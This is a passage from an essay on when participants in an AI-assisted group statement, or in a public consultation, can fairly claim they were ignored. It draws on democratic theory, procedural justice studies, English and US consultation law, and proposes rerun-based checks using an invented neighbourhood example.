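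Pettit looks instead at whether the losers have grounds for suspicion. In his view, citizens' control over the state must be strong enough, and shared equally enough, to give people who hate a public decision grounds for regarding their defeat as "just tough luck". Someone who opposes a decision to build a prison in her backyard, for example, should not have to take her defeat as a sign that officials were hostile or indifferent to her.

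The test doesn't depend on what she actually thinks, because she may be mistaken about the officials' motives. It also doesn't require her to stop campaigning against the prison. A decision can pass the test even if an official was hostile to her, as long as the system, working properly, would have produced the same decision without his hostility. In that case, she lost by bad luck. This is like a removal test applied to the official's ill will instead of the participant's input.

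Suppose the official who runs the council's system dislikes Eve. If he feeds in all five paragraphs, follows the published procedure and enjoys the result, Eve has been unlucky. Now suppose the system lets him choose freely among sixteen drafts, and he picks the one that leaves out deliveries. That text might be no worse than one a fair count would have chosen, but Eve has no good reason to believe that, and the council can't easily give her one. An organiser who wants to pass the test should fix the selection rule in advance and publish it.

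The test is less helpful to Ana because it concerns people who are unhappy with a decision. If a careless official throws away her paragraph and publishes a text she likes, she has no bad luck to explain. A coin toss would also seem to pass the test, since its outcome is pure luck. Pettit wouldn't accept government by coin toss, because he requires citizens to control the state by electing representatives and by contesting decisions in the courts, in the media and on the streets. That requirement addresses the sham consultation better than the test does. On the high street, it would mean that residents can choose or reject the system that represents them and challenge what it writes.

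### Influence in both directions

Equal influence, as described so far, runs one way, from participants to the text. Bistagnino (2025), in *Rescuing Democratic Representation From Equal Influence*, objects that this leaves out much of what is valuable in democratic representation. On her reading, Kolodny expects citizens to have directive control over their representatives, so that they dictate what representatives do as well as choose who holds office. She thinks this reduces representatives to carrying out instructions. Following the political theorist Jane Mansbridge, she describes representation as "recursive", meaning that citizens and representatives listen to one another, argue, and revise their views.

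Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, concedes some points in reply. Representatives may try to change people's minds by rational argument, but not by deception or manipulation. They may also practise "anticipatory" representation, acting on how they expect voters to judge them at the next election. They may even follow their own judgement, if voters elected them to do that. But he rules out as undemocratic any policy that nobody could plausibly interpret as the people's will, where a process with equal opportunities for influence determines what that will is. A representative who has tried to persuade the public and demonstrably failed can't call the policy democratic, even if it is the right one.

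Kolodny also doubts that a whole country can hold anything like a discussion, because it has too many people. That objection has little force against five neighbours, or against a system that lets people read and criticise a draft. The Habermas Machine's critique round is closer to Bistagnino's ideal than an election is, though the participants never answer one another directly.

Kolodny's concessions suggest some limits for such systems. The council may publish a draft that argues for the closure and hope it persuades Eve. If she and most of the others reject it, the council may still close the street for good reasons, but it can't present the draft as what the residents want. Using a machine to predict how Eve would rank the drafts is something like anticipatory representation. It gives her influence if the prediction depends on her paragraph or if she can overrule it with her real ranking.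 If the system predicted her ranking from her age and address without her input, the prediction might be correct, but she would have no more influence than she has under the agreeable dictator.

Bistagnino could answer that mutual understanding is worth having whatever its results. Kolodny agrees, but notes that people could understand one another's views just as well if their deliberations had no influence on policy. So the value of the exchange doesn't by itself show that participants have a claim to influence. If the residents came to understand one another through an evening's discussion, but the council then published a text it had written the week before, the residents would have gained something from the discussion and would still have a complaint.

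### Influence in the wrong direction

A participant may not want the influence she has, though the discussion so far has assumed she would. Suppose a fault in the council's software reverses the sign of Eve's position, recording her −3 as +3. The average of the five positions is now 2.2 (11/5), whereas without her it would be 2. Including her has moved the statement further from her actual position.

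If the council checked only the size of each person's influence, it would miss the fault. Switching Eve from −3 to +2 would change her recorded position from +3 to −2 and move the average by 1.0, as far as a switch of the same size by anyone else would. So Eve has equal influence, and by the first premise the council hasn't ignored her. But she would have done better to stay at home, and she clearly has grounds for complaint.

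If she knew about the fault, she could write in favour of the closure and get her real view counted. That would give her influence in the right direction, but only by lying, and it isn't what Kolodny means by informed and autonomous influence. Because she doesn't know, her opinion counts in favour of the closure she opposes.

Requiring that a participant's input never push the statement away from her view is the obvious repair, but it is too strict for voting rules, because the no-show paradox affects every rule of the kind that the Habermas Machine uses. The Schulze method does satisfy a weaker requirement, monotonicity, under which ranking an option higher never makes it lose. However, monotonicity applies only to how the rankings are counted. The language model that writes the drafts might still respond to a more forceful paragraph about deliveries with a more forceful dismissal. The council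 could test for this by running the system many times on milder and stronger versions of the same paragraph.

But if the influence has to be in the right direction, we have to say which direction is right, and that means comparing the text with what Eve thinks. The defender of influence began by setting aside whether the text matches her view, and now has to return to that question.

Even then, a person isn't always wronged when her input moves the statement away from her view. Suppose the council's clerk reads Eve's paragraph, calls the shops and learns that nearly all their deliveries arrive before eight. He adds to the draft that the closure would not affect most deliveries. He would never have called without Eve's paragraph, so her input has strengthened the case for closing the street. She might be annoyed, or glad that readers now know the question came up. Either way, the clerk has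 answered her reason. The software fault and the clerk's call could shift the statement by the same amount in the same direction, but they differ in how her reason was handled.

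## Being considered, and how a claim of being ignored can be checked

Unlike the faulty software, the clerk who called the shops took Eve's reason into account. If the shops had been unable to tell him when their vans came, he might have left the draft unchanged. Eve would then have had no influence on the draft, which would still have opposed her, but she could hardly say that he had ignored her.

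Perhaps a participant has a claim to consideration. The council considers her input when whoever settles the text understands what she wrote and gives it the weight it deserves as a reason, while the text can still change. An official hasn't considered Eve's paragraph if he reads it only after the statement has gone to the printers, or if he dismisses it because she is always complaining. The philosopher Miranda Fricker describes a related wrong in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), testimonial injustice, in which a hearer gives someone's word too little credit because of a prejudice about people like her.

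Judges routinely consider arguments they reject. A judge can read the losing side's case closely and answer it, yet give a judgment that neither follows that case nor represents the person who made it. A person can also influence a text without being considered. If Eve uses the word "deliveries" and the council's software adds a sentence about vans whenever it finds that word, she has changed the text although nobody has weighed what she wrote.

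### Would a better argument have changed the text?

If nothing Eve could have written would have changed the statement, then the council read her paragraph only for show. This partly supports the view that the council considered her paragraph if she could have influenced the statement under other circumstances, by making a better argument.

But the condition can hold even when nobody has read what a person wrote. The software discarded Ana's paragraph as a duplicate before anyone read it, though it would have forwarded a different and better argument.

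The opposite case, with real consideration but no openness to a better argument, is harder to find. Suppose the clerk reads all five paragraphs carefully, but a councillor has secretly decided to restore "We support closing the high street" whatever the clerk writes. The clerk considered Eve's paragraph, yet no argument could have changed the published text. However, the councillor settled that text and was never open to persuasion, so the council did not consider Eve's paragraph.

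The council also has to be open to reasons. If it would have rewritten the statement because Eve threatened to sue, but not because she produced delivery records, it is responding to the wrong thing. So her paragraph was considered only if the statement would have changed in response to a better reason, and somebody or something took in the reason she gave. An experiment can test the first condition, but only a record of what happened to her paragraph can show the second.

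Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can weigh a reason. The council can partly avoid this question by checking whether the output changes when a reason gets better but not when only the tone changes. Anyone who thinks consideration requires understanding will want an official to read the paragraphs as well.

### Do people value a hearing that changes nothing?

Psychologists call the chance to state one's view "voice". In "Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice" (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether people value voice apart from its effect on the decision. An experimenter set a goal for 179 undergraduates working on a task. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. The researchers also varied whether students received relevant information about the task, irrelevant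 information or none.

Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who never spoke. Relevant information also raised the ratings. The students' sense of control over the goal accounted for only part of the effect of speaking.

The students who spoke afterwards could no longer affect the goal, but they still found the procedure fairer than students who had no say. This suggests that people care about a hearing for its own sake. Students who spoke beforehand found it fairer still, which suggests that people also care about having an effect. But these students had little at stake, and the ratings measure how fair a procedure seems. An organiser could exploit the result by inviting comments on a decision he has already made.

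Later research mostly accepts both motives. *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000) reports two laboratory studies in which people's wish to speak varied with the characteristics of the authority hearing the grievance. In the two studies in *Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003), people assessed their own written assignments after the researchers promised them different amounts of influence on the evaluation. The more they felt their voice was appreciated, the fairer they found the process.

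In a 1987 article on Chicago residents' dealings with the police and the courts, Tom Tyler found that the chance to speak made a procedure seem fairer, apart from any influence on the outcome, only if people believed that the authority had considered what they said. In the late 1970s, Robert Folger and his colleagues described a "frustration effect", in which people who have had a say resent a bad outcome more than people who have had none, for instance after learning that others also think it unfair.

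In 2012, Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel named the workplace version "pseudo voice", where managers ask for opinions without intending to consider them. In their survey of 137 employees of a healthcare organisation, those who thought their manager disregarded input spoke up less, and speaking up less went with more conflict among colleagues. The survey was taken at one time, so it can't show which came first. Conflict in a team may also lead people to think worse of their managers.

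This research is about when people feel ignored, which can differ from when they are ignored. Eve might be content after a polite hearing that was a sham, or furious after a genuine one because she lost. Lind and Tyler also concluded from earlier studies that fair procedures improve people's attitudes to an institution more than their attitudes to a particular result, so a good hearing might raise Eve's opinion of the council without making her accept the closure.

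### Conscientious consideration in English law

English judges use a test for consideration that doesn't depend on how anybody felt. It comes from a 1985 case about the London borough of Brent's decision to close two schools, in which the judge accepted four requirements proposed by the barrister Stephen Sedley. The authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow them enough time, and ensure that their responses are "conscientiously taken into account".

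The UK Supreme Court endorsed these requirements in 2014, in a case against another London borough, Haringey. The government had cut the money for council tax relief, and Haringey proposed to pass the cut on to working-age residents who received the relief. It delivered a consultation document to 36,000 households and got back 1,251 questionnaires and 36 letters and emails. In the document, Haringey assumed that the relief would fall and asked only how to share out the loss. The document didn't mention raising council tax, cutting services or drawing on reserves.

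One of the emails came from the Reverend Paul Nicolson, an anti-poverty campaigner, who opposed the cut altogether. An official replied that his email was unclear about which group he wanted to protect. Nicolson answered that other councils were absorbing the cut, and asked why Haringey couldn't. The official had read his email and replied personally, but had treated his objection as an unclear answer to a different question. Lord Wilson, who gave the main judgment, thought Nicolson's later protest "well-directed", and the court held the consultation unlawful.

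Wilson gave three purposes for consulting people. Consultation leads to better decisions, avoids the sense of injustice that people would otherwise feel, and reflects the democratic principle. Psychologists study the second purpose. The first explains why a good argument from one person can matter more than a common opinion.

Conscientious consideration applies to the particular points people raise. In 2017 the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime decided to close 37 London police stations. Local Government Lawyer's *Decision to close 36 police stations in London lawful, Divisional Court rules* reports that the judges criticised the consultation heavily but upheld every closure except Wimbledon's. Local Liberal Democrats had argued against closing that station before anyone had assessed the effect of new technology, and the Mayor's Office had failed to consider this. The same argument could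 have applied to other stations, but the court had no evidence that anyone had made it about them, so it let those closures stand.

On this approach, a public body must consider what people actually submit. Eve has grounds to complain if she mentioned deliveries and nobody weighed the point, but not if she kept it to herself, even if it was a good point.

English law requires much less proof. The Court of Appeal has held that an authority need not publicise every submission. HSF Kramer's *When is a duty to re-consult triggered* (2017) covers a 2017 dispute about how courts calculate compensation. The judge thought that the Lord Chancellor didn't have to publish a response to show that the consultation had been taken into account. An individual might therefore struggle to find out whether anybody considered her point.

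A claimant who wins may also gain little. The Supreme Court declared Haringey's consultation unlawful but declined to order a new one, because the scheme had been running for two years. Since 2015 the High Court has also had to refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct, unless an exceptional public interest justifies one. This is again a removal test, applied to the public body's mistake. A body can breach its duty to consider a response even if that response would have changed nothing, but the person who sent it may then get no remedy.

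Judges seem reluctant to accept the argument "we would have done the same anyway". Solicitors Journal's *R (BUJ) v London Borough of Bromley* describes an appeal over an adult education centre that the borough had closed without consulting the centre's users. The court quashed the closure because it was not enough that the same outcome was possible, perhaps even probable, even with consultation. In *The “highly likely” test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act*, Jackson identifies a 2025 immigration case as the first in which an appeal court reversed a refusal of relief under this rule.

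### Answering comments in the United States

Before making most rules, an American federal agency must publish its proposal and invite comments. *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), a set of recommendations from ACUS, the federal advisory body on administrative procedure, explains that the agency must consider the relevant material in the comments. If somebody challenges the rule, courts require the agency to show that it considered and answered every comment that raised a significant issue.

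If the residents' council followed this rule, it would have to publish an answer to Eve's point about deliveries, perhaps that most vans arrive before eight. The answer would let her see whether anyone had understood her, and give her something to dispute. It wouldn't prove that anybody had an open mind, because a skilled official can write a good answer to an argument after making the decision.

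Mass comments raise Ana's problem on a much larger scale. The Center for Progressive Reform notes that a 2017 rulemaking on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, drew more than 20 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. But many mass comments come from real people who submit the same text, written by a campaign group, much as Ana and Ben copied from a leaflet.

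ACUS recommends software that groups identical or substantively identical comments. An agency may then post one example from each group, but it should include the copies in any total it reports and, if possible, report the number of copies separately. It should also consider that people want to check that their comment arrived. ACUS deliberately leaves open how much weight, if any, an agency should give to the number of people who take a position. A writer for the Center for Progressive Reform thinks agencies should take these expressions of public preference more seriously.

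Grouping identical comments makes sense when an agency wants reasons. Once an official has weighed Ben's sentences about child safety, Ana's identical sentences add no further reason. If the council deletes her copy but records that two residents sent the text, it loses very little. But a group statement is also meant to show what the group thinks, so the number of senders matters more than it does for most rules. If the council discards 98 of 99 matching paragraphs without recording them, the system will receive one opinion in favour of the closure and one against.

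The software also has to be right when it treats two comments as the same. If Ana copied the leaflet but added that lorries pass the school gate at half past eight, a program that kept only Ben's version would discard a reason that nobody else gave.

### When officials read through software

British officials increasingly see consultation responses after software has sorted them. DSIT's *Consult* describes the science and technology department's own tool, which generates a list of topics for each question and assigns responses to them for officials to analyse further. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* (December 2025) covers a similar system. The department had used it on 200,000 responses and estimates that it saves 50% to 70% of the cost.

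A topic count is a minimal form of consideration. An official who sees "deliveries: 1" learns that the subject came up, but she has to open the response to learn that Eve opposes the closure, and why.

Accuracy figures also need care. The government's announcement, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, reports that Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. Agreeing with at least one of two groups is easier than agreeing with a particular one. If each judgement was a single label, the tool could match both groups at most 55% of the time and exactly one of them at most 45% of the time, so its average agreement with a single group would be between about 60% and 69%. That is still higher than the experts' 55%, but by much less than the 83% figure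 suggests.

The Department for Transport compared its tool's analysis with that of people who had not seen the tool's work, and also had reviewers correct the tool's analysis directly. The blind comparison is the better evidence, because reviewers who have already seen a plausible answer may miss its mistakes. The department also checked whether the tool was less accurate on responses from people with particular protected characteristics, which an overall accuracy figure could hide. After trials in local planning, MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) concluded that its tool was not a replacement for officers' expertise and worked best with quality checks.

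### Five checks on an AI-written statement

If Ana or Eve tells the council that it ignored her, the council could look into it by asking five questions:

1. Was her paragraph in the text that the system received?
2. If the council replaces her paragraph, does the statement change by more than it does between runs on identical input?
3. Does the statement change if the council replaces the paragraphs of everyone who shares her view?
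4. Do the same replacements have the same effect for other people in a like position?
5. Does she say that the statement gives her view as the group's, mentions it or misstates it?

The council can answer the first question from the system's log, which should record the exact input, including the order of the paragraphs, and the model version. Finding her paragraph there doesn't prove it had any effect, but if it is missing, the council has found a serious fault and can stop to fix it.

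The council has to run the system again to answer the next three questions. It should decide beforehand which features of the statement to look for, and have someone record them without knowing which input produced which text. Only the participant can answer the last question.

### Ana and Eve's results

The figures in this example are invented. The council runs its system 200 times on each of five inputs, shuffling the paragraphs every time, and counts how many statements have each feature. When it switches people to another view, it words each new paragraph differently so that the system doesn't receive copies.

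| Input | Supports the closure | Gives child safety as a reason | Mentions deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five paragraphs as written | 196 | 188 | 180 |
| The same five again | 197 | 185 | 176 |
| Ana switched to Eve's view | 191 | 184 | 185 |
| Eve switched to Ana's view | 199 | 190 | 22 |
| Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev switched to Eve's view | 4 | 47 | 198 |

The first two rows show how much the counts vary when nothing has changed. For a feature that appears in about 90% of statements, a difference of up to about 12 in 200 could easily be due to chance.

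Ana's paragraph was in the log. Switching her view alone has no effect that the council can distinguish from chance, though the test could have missed an effect of a few percentage points. Switching the views of all four supporters reverses the statement. The council then repeats the single switch for Ben, Chloe and Dev in turn, and each time between 189 and 193 of the statements still support the closure. Ana says the published text gives her view. None of this supports a complaint, because hers was one of four paragraphs that together decided the statement's position, and the system treated it like the others.

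In the last row, 47 statements mention child safety although no paragraph does, so the model sometimes adds that reason. Ana therefore can't be certain that the sentence she recognises came from any resident.

Eve's paragraph was in the log too. Switching her view cuts mentions of deliveries from 180 to 22, so she clearly influenced that part of the text. The switch has no detectable effect on the text's support for the closure. Eve is the only person with her view, so she forms a bloc of one.

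To find out whether the system responds to her reasons, the council tries three additions to her paragraph. When it adds that the chemist's medicines arrive at two in the afternoon, 131 of 200 statements allow afternoon deliveries, compared with 3 before. When it adds only that she feels extremely strongly, 5 statements allow them. The council also tries a bad reason, that drivers prefer the afternoon light, because a system that copied in any new detail would pass the first two trials. With that addition, 9 statements allow afternoon deliveries. We would expect these results if the system were sensitive to the quality of her reasons, though three examples are far from proof.

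Nobody else is in Eve's position, so for the fourth question the council invents a mirror group, with four residents against the closure because of deliveries and one in favour because of child safety. The lone supporter's reason appears in 171 statements and Eve's in 180. The difference could be chance, but the supporter's count is slightly inflated because the model sometimes mentions children even when nobody has raised them. The council could also correct the spelling in Eve's paragraph and run the system again. If it then mentioned deliveries much more often, Eve could object that it gave less weight to people who write badly.

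Eve says the statement misstates her view, because "We support" includes her. So the checks support a complaint that the council spoke for her falsely, but count against a complaint that it left her out of the process. Changing the wording would help her more than further runs, which wouldn't help at all.

Other results would have supported other complaints:

| What the council finds | Complaint it supports |
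|---|---|
| Her paragraph reached neither the system nor an official | nobody considered what she wrote |
| Replacing everybody's paragraphs leaves the statement the same | the consultation was a sham |
| The same switch has less effect for her than for others in a like position | she had unequal influence |
| Good and bad reasons have the same effect | the system didn't weigh reasons on their merits |
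| The statement attributes to her a view that she rejects | the council misrepresented her |
| Her own switch has no effect, but her bloc's does | none, from this result alone |

But the council published only one statement. If that was one of the 20 that didn't mention deliveries, Eve's sentence was left out by chance, even though the system usually includes it. She could reasonably ask why the council relied on a single run when it knew the runs differed.

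### What the checks cost and what they miss

The checks on Ana and Eve take twelve sets of 200 statements, or 2,400 statements. Ye and Yoganarasimhan's figures imply a cost of about half a cent per summary, so generating them would cost about $12. Reading them would take somebody 80 hours, at two minutes each. The council could have a second language model read them, but it would then have to check that model's mistakes. For a large consultation, it makes more sense to run the checks when somebody complains, and on a random sample of other participants, than for everybody.

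Running many checks also produces false alarms. If the council tests five residents on three features at the usual 5% significance level, and the fifteen results are independent, there is about a 54% chance that at least one will look like an effect when there is none. A stricter standard reduces this risk, but the council will then need more runs to detect real effects.

Some processes can't be fully rerun because they depend on how participants respond along the way. In the Habermas Machine's later rounds, participants rank the drafts and criticise the winner. If Eve's paragraph had been different, Ben might have seen a different draft and written a different critique, and the council can't find out what he would have written. It could use a model to predict his critique, but the check would then partly test the prediction. Otherwise, it can check only the steps before the participants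 respond.

Wording can change a great deal while the substance stays the same. "Vans should still be able to reach the shops" and "The closure must leave room for deliveries" have few words in common, but they ask for much the same thing. "Vans should not be able to reach the shops" changes one word of the first sentence and reverses its meaning. A council that counted altered words would score the rewording as a large change and the reversal as a small one. It can judge the features by meaning instead, and it can also replace Eve's paragraph with a paraphrase of the same view. If a change in the statement also appears after that replacement, it is probably a response to her phrasing.

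### If the council published the scores

Residents might ask the council to publish how much each of them influenced the statement, but publishing the results of the removal test would give them a reason to misreport their views. Suppose the aggregator is an average and Ana wants a higher score. Her marginal influence is 0.25 if she honestly reports +2, and 0.45 if she exaggerates and reports +3. She gets the highest score, 0.75, by reporting −3, the opposite of her real opinion, because the test measures how far she moves the result but not in which direction.

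An average encourages exaggeration even without published scores. If Eve's real position were −1, reporting −3 would move the result from 1.4 to 1.0, closer to what she wants. Publishing the scores would also give a motive to people like Ana, who could get the statement they wanted without exaggerating. A median gives much less reason to exaggerate, because a resident on one side of it can't move it by going further out. A list of reasons would encourage people to think up something nobody else had mentioned, whether or not they cared about it.

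Publication would also let the whole street identify the dissenter in the group of five, because whoever opposed the closure would have a score of 1.0 and the other four would have 0.25. The council could instead give each participant her own results in private after the statement is final, though in a monthly consultation people would still learn what raises their score. If the statement were an average, publishing the results of equal-sized switches would do less harm, because everybody would get the same score.
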